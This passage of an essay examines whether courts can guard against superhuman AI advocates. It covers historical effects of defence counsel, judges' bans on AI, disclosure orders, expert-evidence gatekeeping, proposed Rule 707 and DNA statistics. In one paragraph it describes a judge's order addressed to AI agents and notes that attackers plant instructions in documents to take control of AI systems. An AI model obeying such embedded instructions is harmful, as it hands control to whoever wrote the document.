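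Opponents had also worried that trials would take longer. In the 1730s the Old Bailey could get through a dozen or more jury trials in a day, and Langbein's *Understanding the Short History of Plea Bargaining* attributes this speed mainly to the absence of lawyers. But ordinary trials were still very short in 1833, when Thomas Wontner estimated that the average one took no more than eight and a half minutes. It is less clear how much time the Act itself added. A defence speech could easily double the length of such a trial, but about three-quarters of defendants had no lawyer to make one.

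The most ambitious attempt to measure the Act's effect on verdicts is by McCannon and Porreca, who used records of about 135,000 defendants at the Old Bailey between 1796 and 1876, about 75 percent of whom were convicted. They compared felonies with lesser offences, for which counsel could already make a full defence, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out. After the Act, the conviction rate for felonies rose by about 2.5 percentage points relative to the lesser offences, and the difference disappeared after roughly twenty years.

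People who feared that eloquence would free the guilty had expected the opposite. Eloquent prosecutors do not seem to have caused the rise either, because it was about the same whether or not the record showed a defence lawyer. In the published version of the study, McCannon and Porreca (2025) suggest that jurors trusted the evidence more once the defence had a full right to challenge it. That is possible, but jurors at most trials saw no lawyer before or after the Act, so it is hard to see what would have changed their minds.

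Guilty pleas are another possible explanation. Digital Panopticon's *The Old Bailey Criminal Trial* notes that they became more common as the death penalty declined, reaching about 20 percent of verdicts from the 1830s. At least some of McCannon and Porreca's calculations count a guilty plea as a conviction. If pleas rose faster for felonies than for lesser offences, the conviction rate would rise even if juries behaved the same way. The comparison is also rough because the law had no clear list of misdemeanours, so McCannon and Porreca had to draw up their own.

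They also found that the conviction rate was about 8 percentage points lower when the trial record suggested that the defendant had counsel. This is a poor estimate of the advocate's effect. Defendants who could afford a lawyer may have had better cases. McCannon and Porreca also identified counsel by searching for terms such as "cross examine". Guilty pleas involve no cross-examination, so they would appear as convictions without a lawyer and make lawyers look more effective than they were.

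Even perfect figures on acquittals would not reveal whether lawyers had misled juries. In an invented example, 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. Defence speeches then raise the number of acquittals from 20 to 26, either because juries stop convicting six innocent people or because they start freeing six more guilty ones:

| | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Acquittals | Wrong verdicts |
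|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before speeches | 72 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Speeches expose weak cases | 72 | 2 | 26 | 10 |
| Speeches mislead juries | 66 | 8 | 26 | 22 |

The acquittal rate is the same in the last two rows, but juries make fewer mistakes in one and more in the other. A historian would need to know who was guilty to tell them apart. Some acquittals were not mistakes about the facts, because jurors might acquit a defendant they thought guilty in order to prevent a hanging. Jurors had less reason to do this as Parliament removed the death penalty from one crime after another.

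In 1836 Parliament heard fears similar to those now raised about AI advocates, and jury trial survived. Opponents of a ban on AI advocates before juries are likely to cite this precedent. It shows that people can exaggerate the danger of letting advocates speak, and that silencing one side has dangers of its own. But the advocates in 1836 were human, and few defendants had one. Lyndhurst answered the worry about misleading speeches by saying that the judge would expose them in summing up, which a judge can do only after following the argument well enough to find the flaw.

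## Setting limits on AI in the courtroom

American judges have begun to restrict AI in their courtrooms, as English judges once restricted defence lawyers. Their main reason is that AI makes mistakes and lawyers fail to catch them. There is very little direct evidence on whether the same limits would protect a tribunal from an AI advocate that argues too well.

### How AI reaches the tribunal

Judges most often encounter AI's work in written documents. In June 2026, a freelancer won about £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business at Wandsworth County Court in London, with help from Garfield, a regulated English law firm that uses AI to prepare cases. Garfield's system wrote the letters, started the claim, drafted the witness statements and assembled the trial documents, according to *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* (Borman, 2026). A human barrister spoke for the freelancer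 at the three-hour trial, and the business had its own solicitor and barrister. Publicity nevertheless called the case the first courtroom win in England by an "AI lawyer" against human opposition. The result also doesn't show how good the AI's work was, because the freelancer might have won with ordinary paperwork.

Lawyers can also use AI to answer a judge's questions during a hearing. In November 2026 Tom Applewhite appeared before Judge Nancy Rosenstengel in a federal court in East St. Louis, Illinois, for a worker suing U.S. Steel over the treatment of his disability. Whenever the judge asked a question, Applewhite typed on his phone, waited, and read out the reply. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, he first said he was writing notes into a system that pulled up his records. When the judge asked whether he was using AI, he said yes. She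 told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using AI.

The third route is an avatar that speaks in the litigant's place. Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself (pro se), got permission to play a recorded video at a New York appeal on March 26, 2025. Neumeister (2025) reports in *A man who used an AI avatar in court* that a smiling young man in a sweater appeared on the screen and introduced himself as "a humble pro se". When one of the judges asked who the man was, Dewald said he had generated him, and she had the video turned off within seconds. She objected that Dewald had not told the court this beforehand. He then argued the appeal in person.

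### Banning live use

On November 30, 2026, Rosenstengel issued an order describing Applewhite's conduct. She did not punish him, but she changed her courtroom guidelines to bar lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial". Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that she objected that Applewhite had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI" without taking time to verify the results. She did not suggest that the AI had been too persuasive. Applewhite's client lost, but according to EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026), the judge said the episode had not affected her ruling.

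A ban on live AI use would take away one advantage of a superhuman advocate, its ability to respond instantly to something unexpected. In *Real-Time AI Advocacy*, the law professor Michael Murray (2026) describes how this might work. A lawyer uploads the opposing expert's report and asks an AI system whether the stated method matches the results. The system finds a discrepancy, the lawyer confirms it, and the system draws a bar chart with the difference in red. Murray says such work used to take days or weeks, because lawyers had to meet, brief a design firm and review its drafts.

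A ban on consulting AI in court would not affect anything the AI did the night before. It could predict several hundred questions that the judge might ask and write an answer to each, for the lawyer to learn or keep in a binder. Lawyers could get around the ban this way, much as English barristers got around the ban on speeches by putting their arguments into questions.

A live ban could also protect the wrong side. In Murray's example, the AI exposes a flaw in the other side's evidence, and an adversarial trial needs somebody to do that. Suppose a company's AI advocate has spent months preparing a misleading case, and its opponent first hears part of it at trial. If neither side can use AI from then on, the company still benefits from that preparation, but the opponent has to rely on what a human can think of on the spot. A ban would do more good where the parties have already exchanged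 their evidence and arguments, since there should then be fewer surprises to answer.

A judge in Madison County, Illinois, chose a less absolute rule. According to Libbra and Shoaff's *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, lawyers there may use AI during depositions and court proceedings only if all parties consent to the specific tool, among other conditions. This would often amount to a ban on superhuman advocates, because a party who expected to lose to one would refuse consent.

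Enforcing a limit on AI depends on the judge noticing its use. Applewhite was easy to catch because he typed on a phone and read from the screen, but an earpiece or a pair of glasses is harder to spot. *Happy Spring Break* (2026), from the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, mentions a witness in a British case who was coached through smart glasses while testifying. The court found out, but nobody knows how many similar cases go undetected. A ban on devices is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, and the U.S. Supreme Court already keeps phones and laptops out of its courtroom. A device ban would be harder on trial lawyers, since many of them keep their exhibits on a laptop.

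### Limiting length and time

Courts already limit how much advocates can say. The main brief in a federal appeal can normally have no more than 13,000 words, and the U.S. Supreme Court usually gives each side half an hour to speak. Trial judges can set time limits too. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld a limit of 26 days per side in an antitrust trial between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T.

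These limits have the best experimental support of any safeguard here, because holding AI persuaders to human length and speed removed their lead over elite debaters. However, that cap was about 55 words per message, and a 13,000-word brief could hold more than 230 such messages. The cap also worked by taking away the AI's advantage in writing speed, which matters much less when a lawyer has weeks to write the brief. Shortening briefs would therefore reduce how much both sides can argue without necessarily narrowing the gap between them.

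A word limit also does not restrict research, or the number of drafts an advocate writes before choosing one. In an invented example, different drafts of a brief vary in how far they move a judge, and about two-thirds of them are within 2 percentage points of the average (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2). The gain from choosing among them depends on how many there are and how well the advocate can predict their effect:

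| Drafts written | Average gain with perfect predictions | Average gain with poor predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points |

"Poor" here means a correlation of 0.3 between the predicted and the actual effect. Bad information about the judge limits the AI advocate in the last column, which is the more realistic one for now because simulated jurors have been unreliable. A court's word limit would not stop the advocate from getting better information, and all of the drafts could be exactly 13,000 words long.

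Length limits are more useful against volume if they cover a whole case. If each motion has its own limit, a party with an AI system can file more motions. Wilkins reports that in September a panel of three Florida judges warned that generative AI was producing a "flood of filings that are difficult to navigate". A total allowance for each side would prevent such a flood, but a judge would need a way to extend it so that a party who used it up early could still respond to an emergency.

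A tight page limit could make things worse when a tribunal cannot check an argument. An advocate who has to compress an inference from millions of sensor readings into ten pages will leave out most of the steps, including any that are wrong. Giving each side equal time can also favor an advocate who is careless with the truth, because a false claim may take ten seconds to make and two minutes to refute.

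### Requiring a human to argue

In both the Garfield and Dewald cases, a human ended up presenting the argument. A court could require this, which would at least keep out an avatar with a face and voice designed to win trust.

On its own, though, the rule that a human must speak would limit the AI's argument very little. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay offered a million dollars to anyone who would argue a U.S. Supreme Court case by wearing AirPods and repeating exactly what its "robot lawyer" said. That would have satisfied the rule, as Applewhite did. The rule has more effect if the court also bans live AI, because the lawyer then has to answer questions without help. A lawyer who does not understand the AI's reasoning will probably be found out by the second or third question. This works best in appeals, where judges question the lawyers. In a jury trial, a lawyer could still deliver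 an AI's closing speech word for word, because the jury stays silent.

Unikowsky, in *Automating oral argument*, thinks DoNotPay was not ambitious enough and that the AI should speak directly to the court. After testing Claude on his own Supreme Court case, he concluded that courts should permit robot lawyers at oral argument, and that this should be the first use of AI in legal practice rather than the last. "I think many of its answers were as good or better than mine", he told Law360. If judges hold oral argument to get their questions answered, there seems to be little reason for them to accept a worse answer because a human gave it.

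His argument is strong for the Supreme Court, where cases usually depend on questions of law, both sides have already filed briefs, and nine experienced judges with law clerks can look up whatever they hear. It does not apply well to a jury that must decide from memory whether a witness lied. His experiment also tested whether the answers were good, not whether they could lead a judge to the wrong result.

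Law Society Journal's *The humanity in justice and the limits of automated advocacy* (2025) argues, in reply to Unikowsky, that language models are mimics that do not reason, and that a lawyer's real work is judging what matters in a dispute. This is a weak basis for keeping them out of court, given how often law professors preferred AI answers, even on hypotheticals. Accountability is a better reason, because a lawyer who deliberately misleads a court can lose the right to practise, while an AI system has no licence to lose. But that threat does not protect the court from a misleading argument that the lawyer sincerely believes, and a superhuman advocate may well persuade its own lawyer before it persuades the court.

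### Disclosing AI authorship

Some judges let lawyers use AI but require them to disclose it. The Southern District of Ohio's *Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* (2025) requires anyone who uses generative AI to help write a document to identify the passages and the platform, and to certify that the submission is accurate. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes a similar order by Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania. Judges want these declarations mostly because AI systems have invented cases that lawyers then cited. That reason will weaken as the systems become more accurate, while the worry about persuasion will grow.

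Disclosing AI authorship would protect a tribunal from persuasion only if it made readers less easily swayed. An early study suggested that it might do so for lawyers. In 2024 Jakub Harašta and colleagues asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate the correctness and language of legal documents, and the participants clearly preferred the ones they believed a human had written. But the study was small, AI writing was worse then, and the participants were not deciding cases.

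A larger experiment on opinions points the other way. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference. The participants were members of the public, so they are closer to jurors than to judges, though they read only short messages. On this evidence, a judge who told the jury that an AI had written a closing speech would do little to weaken it.

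Even if labels did make tribunals sceptical, the scepticism would not depend on the merits, so it would help when the AI argued the weaker case and do harm when it argued the better one. Disclosure may still help a court decide where to look first. A law clerk with one afternoon could start with the marked passages, but the marks will no longer narrow the search once most briefs contain AI writing throughout.

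### What limits cost weaker litigants

Applewhite defended his AI system as a way to level the playing field between employees and employers with more resources, according to IT之家's *美国一律师打官司照着AI回答内容辩护，气得法官修改法庭准则* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on his interview with Reuters. Other cases support this argument better than his own does. Garfield's client reportedly spent about £400 on legal costs to recover £7,000. The firm has handled about 600 claims worth a little over £500,000 in total, an average of less than £1,000 each, and few people would pay a lawyer to pursue a debt of that size. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* describes a Californian without a lawyer who used only AI tools and got a $55,000 judgment overturned on appeal.

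Dewald used an avatar because he mumbles and stumbles over his words, while his opponents could hire someone who speaks clearly. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that nervousness can help a litigant like him, because a conscientious judge will ask questions that bring out points a confused litigant did not know were useful. The site adds that an AI would confidently argue the wrong point and get no such help. Some judges may ask such questions, but relying on that is risky for a litigant, and a good AI advocate would already have found the useful points.

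The people who would lose most from a ban are also the most likely to obey it in full. The Northern District of Ohio's *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* forbids lawyers and self-represented parties from using AI to prepare any filing, with penalties that include dismissal of the lawsuit. It exempts legal search engines such as Westlaw and ordinary ones such as Google. But Westlaw now sells its own generative AI, and Google puts AI summaries above its search results. Magistrate Judge Jonathan Greenberg's *Order on the Use of Generative AI* closes the Google gap by extending the ban to those summaries, so a self-represented litigant could break the rule by relying on the summary at the top of the page. A large firm, however, can pay people to rewrite an AI's research in their own words, and no judge could tell from the brief.

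Greenberg also prohibits undisclosed ghostwriting by human lawyers, which poses the same enforcement problem because a judge sees only the finished document. Rosenstengel tried to get AI systems to help with enforcement. A footnote in her order addresses "any AI agent reading this order", and Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026) says that it asks such agents to warn their users. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), doubts that it will have any effect. One technical reason to share his doubt is that developers train AI systems to be wary of instructions inside documents, because attackers use them to take control. A system can't easily tell that this one came from a judge.

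## Deciding which expert evidence may be heard

Even if a court bars AI advocates from the courtroom, their reasoning can reach the jury through expert witnesses, because an AI system can help design an expert's analysis and write the report. American judges must screen expert evidence for reliability before a jury hears it. This screening is stricter than any that courts apply to lawyers' arguments, but many judges lack the scientific knowledge to do it well.

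### From Frye to Daubert

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., in 1922, wanted the psychologist William Marston to testify that Frye had passed a lie-detector test based on changes in blood pressure. The judge did not allow the testimony. An appeals court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923), because the test had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

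A judge can apply the Frye test without understanding the science, by finding out what people in the field think. But the test excludes a sound new method until the field accepts it, and it admits a poor one if the field consists of people who practise it. New York and Illinois are among the few states that still use the test.

The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that both mothers took during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of existing data. The lower courts rejected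 this evidence because scientists did not generally accept such methods. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have asked a broader question, whether the methods were reliable, and suggested five things to consider:

1. Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so? The majority drew here on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability, that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong.
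2. Have other scientists reviewed the work, usually for publication in a journal?
3. How often does the technique give a wrong answer?
4. Do standards govern how people carry it out?
5. Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

No single answer decides whether the evidence may be heard. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by falsifiability and suspected that some other federal judges would be too. He accepted that judges had some gatekeeping to do, but not that it required them to become "amateur scientists". The majority had more confidence in judges, and also trusted cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful jury instructions to deal with "shaky but admissible evidence".

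The families lost anyway. When the case went back to the appeals court, the judges excluded the experts under the new test. They added another consideration, whether an expert had done the research independently of the lawsuit or only to testify.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. It also told appeals courts to overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite rulings on the same method, and both can survive appeal.

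*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping from scientists to all experts. After a tyre blew out and a passenger died, an engineer examined the tyre by eye and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect, although the tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. The Court upheld the exclusion of the engineer's opinion and said that experts must be as rigorous in court as they are in their ordinary work. Judges learn the three decisions together from guides such as the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony*.

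### One opinion under Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now gives judges a step-by-step test for these decisions. In a hypothetical pollution suit, residents blame the northern of two factories for a solvent in their town's wells. They want a hydrologist to testify that the solvent came from that factory. The hydrologist fed readings from 60 monitoring wells into a computer model that traces groundwater back to its source. Before trial, the factory's lawyers ask the judge to exclude the opinion.

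The hydrologist must be qualified, and a doctorate and 15 years of similar work would be enough to show this. The testimony must also help the fact-finder, and it would here because jurors cannot trace the path of groundwater by themselves.

The opinion must then rest on sufficient data. The factory's lawyers point out that none of the 60 wells is near the southern factory, so the model was unlikely to identify it as the source. This could lead the judge to exclude the opinion, but suppose the residents produce older readings from the south, and adding them does not change the result.

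Next, the judge considers whether the method is reliable, and it does well on all five Daubert factors. The model predicts where solvent will turn up, so anyone can test it by drilling a new well. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method. Researchers have tried it on 40 spills from known sources, and it identified the right source 36 times, an error rate of 10 percent. A professional body publishes instructions for using it, and most hydrologists accept it.

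Finally, the opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to this case. The instructions require local rainfall figures, but the hydrologist used figures from an airport 50 miles away. The hydrologist also calls the conclusion certain, although the method is wrong one time in ten. The judge could exclude the opinion, or admit it only if the hydrologist reruns the model and drops the claim of certainty.

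A judge who doubts the hydrologist's conclusion should still admit it if the method and its application pass the admissibility test. The jury then decides which factory leaked, and may reject the hydrologist's conclusion.

The residents have to satisfy the judge on each requirement by a preponderance of the evidence. That was already the law, but many courts had left weak data or careless application for the jury to weigh, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 therefore wrote the standard into Rule 702. Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* describes a second change. Judges used to ask whether the expert had applied the method reliably, and now they ask whether "the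 expert's opinion reflects a reliable application" of it. The new wording gives judges a clearer basis for stopping an expert who used a good method from claiming more than the method supports.

### How well judges understand the science

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges and found some support for Rehnquist's worry. Nearly all the judges approved of gatekeeping, but when asked to explain how they would apply the Daubert factors, only about 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability and about 4 percent error rate. Most understood peer review and general acceptance. The judges could apply the criteria that depend on other scientists' opinions but struggled with those that require some scientific reasoning from the judge.

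The survey is old, and a judge who explains a concept badly to a researcher might still apply it properly. In a real case, the judge would also have briefs from both sides explaining what an error rate is and why it matters. The briefs help if both explain it well. But if a superhuman advocate writes one of them, a judge who does not already understand the concept may learn it from the side that benefits from slanting it.

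Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) asked Florida judges whether they would let a psychologist testify about a study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as no control group. The researchers also varied whether the study had gone through peer review. Neither difference had a detectable effect on whether the judges would admit the evidence.

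Only about 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the evidence, so a difference between their treatment of sound and flawed studies would have been hard to detect. Some may have objected to psychological evidence in general. But if judges really do admit sound and flawed studies at the same rate, gatekeeping does not increase the share of sound studies that juries hear. Suppose that parties offer 100 sound studies and 100 flawed ones, and judges admit 17 of each. Half of the studies that reach juries are flawed, the same share as without gatekeeping.

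The choice of legal test may matter less than the judge's knowledge. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon (2005) studied how often defendants in injury suits moved their cases from state to federal court. Defendants should do this more often if the federal test is tougher on plaintiffs' experts. Whether a state used Frye or Daubert made no noticeable difference to how often they did.

Training judges might help, though perhaps not in complex cases, where a superhuman advocate would do most harm. In a study of antitrust cases, Michael Baye and Joshua Wright (2011) found that parties were less likely to appeal decisions by judges who had taken basic economics courses, but only in simpler cases. Appeals are a rough measure of a decision's quality, since a party may appeal a correct decision if enough money is at stake.

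Many judges also consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center publishes with the National Academies. The fourth edition, released at the end of 2025, added a chapter on artificial intelligence. In February 2026 the Center removed another new chapter, on climate science, after Republican state attorneys general complained that it was biased. The National Academies kept the chapter in their own copy. The dispute shows that parties have reason to fight over what judges read. An advocate who changed the manual could influence far more cases than one who won a single hearing.

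### Forensic evidence that judges kept admitting

Judges have often admitted forensic methods that scientists had criticised for years. A jury convicted Ray Krone of murdering a bartender in Phoenix after an expert testified that Krone's teeth matched bite marks on the victim. A second jury convicted him at a retrial. In 2002 DNA pointed to another man, and Arizona released Krone after ten years in prison.

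In 2009 the National Research Council reported that, apart from DNA analysis, nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method could consistently link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting scientific standards. It considered fingerprint comparison valid but warned that false matches could be more common than jurors might expect. The false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. An advocate who has to give the judge an error rate could cite either figure.

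Eric Lander, who co-chaired the council's project, tried to get the evidence rules to address the problem. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the rules committee's reporter recalls telling Lander that the committee can publish explanatory notes only when it amends a rule. Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" in Rule 702 to justify a long note on forensic evidence. The committee could not, but its note to the later amendment, as quoted by JD Supra, says forensic experts should avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective.

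Judges seem to exclude some parties' experts more readily than others'. In a review of published rulings from the years after Daubert, the law professor Michael Risinger (2000) found that companies and other civil defendants usually succeeded in excluding plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost never succeeded in excluding the prosecution's. Differences in the evidence could explain some of this, but so could resources, because a company can pay specialists to attack an expert's method and a public defender usually cannot. An AI advocate could help by reading every validation study of a forensic method overnight and drafting the motion to exclude it, so that the judge would at least see the known weaknesses.

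### When the expert is a machine

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, and an AI system is not a witness. If an engineer relies on an AI system, the judge can examine whether the engineer had good reason to. But a police officer might put a photograph through facial recognition software and tell the jury whom it identified, without knowing how the software works. Furman's report says that Rule 702 does not clearly cover this situation.

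In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to fill the gap. It would have applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the drafters' example of an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The committee had voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed.

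Commenters disagreed about whether the problem existed. According to U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because AI evidence includes tools that are not generative, such as facial recognition, and published opinions omit most of what happens at trials. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to replace experts with software. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this".

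In May 2026 the committee revised the draft. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

Under a draft note to the rule, a judge should usually exclude an AI system's results if nobody can explain them, but a party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and show, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. If no human could follow a system's inference from millions of sensor readings, the judge would instead check how often the system had been right about other spills. This works for a task that a system performs repeatedly, like matching faces, but it works badly for an argument that an AI advocate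 invents for one case, because there are no earlier results to count. Even when the approach works, the fact-finder still has to take the conclusion on trust.

As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force. In May, the committee decided to consult technical experts before going further and agreed that the revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

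The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would fill the gap another way, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an article that Solum (2026) recommends in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, he points out that no federal rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would be hearsay, which courts generally exclude, with many exceptions. Furman's committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In Canada, Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is drafting its own rules.

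### Reports written to pass the test

The Daubert factors are public, so an advocate can prepare an expert's report to satisfy each of them. Lawyers did this long before AI. Georgia-Pacific, facing lawsuits over asbestos in its building products, paid for studies that appeared in scientific journals, and its lawyers suggested changes to the manuscripts. In 2013 a New York appeals court ordered a judge to review the company's internal documents to see whether the project had furthered a fraud. A judge who asked only whether the studies had passed peer review would not have learned about the company's funding or its lawyers' suggestions.

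AI makes such preparation cheaper, especially for error rates. Suppose that a method for tracing pollution names the wrong source 20 percent of the time, and that the advocate tests it on 20 past spills from known sources. The advocate then tries other versions of the method with slightly different settings, all equally unreliable, and gives the expert the one that made the fewest errors. The chance of finding a version that made at most one error, and so appears to be wrong no more than 5 percent of the time, rises quickly with the number of attempts:

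| Versions tried | Chance that at least one appears 95% accurate or better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 97% |

The calculation assumes each version makes errors independently. Real versions would share many errors, so the advocate would need more attempts, but an AI system could run thousands. Every number in the expert's report would be true, and the expert might not know about the other versions.

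The opponent might not find out either. Federal procedure generally protects draft expert reports from disclosure, along with the work of consultants a party does not call to testify. An advocate could therefore run the search through a consultant and pass only the winning version to the witness. A judge could prevent this by having both sides agree on test spills that neither has used, and testing the expert's method on those. But the judge would have to understand why the original error rate was misleading, which is a harder question than the ones most judges struggled with in Gatowski's survey.

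In Daubert, the appeals court also asked whether the research was independent of the lawsuit. That test is harder to satisfy by rewriting a report, but a company that expects to face lawsuits for decades can commission the research years before anyone sues.

### Arguments that no judge screens

Gatekeeping does not cover closing arguments, because they are not evidence. Suppose the judge in the pollution suit excludes the hydrologist, but the well readings and the factory's delivery records are still in evidence. The residents' lawyer tells the jury that solvent levels rose eleven days after each of six night deliveries, and that this cannot be a coincidence. An AI advocate found the pattern by searching thousands of combinations of wells, dates and delays, so it could easily be a coincidence. The lawyer does not have to defend that method before the judge, as an expert making the same claim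 would.

Lawyers may ask jurors to draw reasonable inferences from the evidence but may not invent facts. Furman's report cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a New York federal court overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". This rule protects a jury against claims with no evidence behind them, but the six deliveries and the rising solvent levels are all in the record, so an objection would probably fail. Charts get slightly more scrutiny. Under Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, a judge may stop a lawyer from using an illustrative aid if its potential to mislead or confuse substantially outweighs its usefulness, but the lawyer does not have to show that the reasoning behind it is reliable.

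Courts could extend the idea behind Rule 707 to lawyers, requiring expert testimony for any inference that would need an expert if a witness offered it. The residents' lawyer would then have to call an expert to explain the eleven-day pattern, and the other side could ask how many patterns the AI system had tried. But a party who could not afford an expert might be unable to make a sound argument. The line between expertise and common sense is also unclear, since jurors notice for themselves when one event keeps following another. Judges would often have to draw that line within seconds, during a closing speech and in front of the jury.

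## Following scientific and statistical evidence

Once a judge has admitted expert evidence, the fact-finder must work out what it proves. People often get this wrong when the evidence includes a probability. The wording of the probability, which advocates can choose, affects which side the mistake favours.

### What a DNA match proves

Suppose the police find a trace of DNA on a broken window. One person in 10,000 has this DNA profile, and the defendant has it. Another 500,000 people live close enough to have left the trace. About 50 of them would match too, so on this evidence alone the chance that the defendant is the source is about 1 in 51, or 2 percent.

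A prosecutor might say that only 1 innocent person in 10,000 would match, so there is only 1 chance in 10,000 that the defendant is innocent. This is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) compares it to assuming that a Spanish speaker is almost certainly Peruvian because almost all Peruvians speak Spanish. Defence lawyers have also used the same reasoning to argue for innocence, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025).

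A defence lawyer might instead commit the *defence attorney's fallacy* by saying that the match is worthless because 50 other people would match. Before the test, the defendant was one of 500,001 possible sources, and the test cut that number to about 51. If any other evidence points to the defendant, the match makes the case against them much stronger.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much the match should count. It is the probability of a match if the defendant is the source, divided by the probability of a match if someone else is. Here that is 1 divided by 1/10,000, or 10,000. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability, a juror should multiply the odds suggested by the other evidence by this ratio:

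| Odds from the other evidence | Odds after the match | Chance that the defendant is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500,000 (nothing else points to the defendant) | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Even a defendant who is certainly the source may be innocent, for example after touching the window on an earlier visit.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory makes no mistakes. If it wrongly reported a match for 1 person in 1,000, it would report matches for about 550 of the 500,000 others, and the defendant's chance of being the source would fall to about 1 in 550. A much rarer profile would barely change this, because even if only one person in a billion had it, the laboratory's errors would still produce about 500 false matches.

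### How people misread a match

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the two fallacies after hearing an experienced prosecutor commit one and a defence lawyer commit the other. They thought several appeal judges had reasoned like the defence lawyer.

In one experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a masked man who had robbed a liquor store. Under a microscope, a hair in the mask looked the same as the suspect's, and 2 percent of people have hair like that. Half the students read that there was only a 2 percent chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The other half read that 2 percent of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million.

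| | Told the chance of a match if innocent | Told how many people would match |
|---|---|---|
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 22% | 4% |
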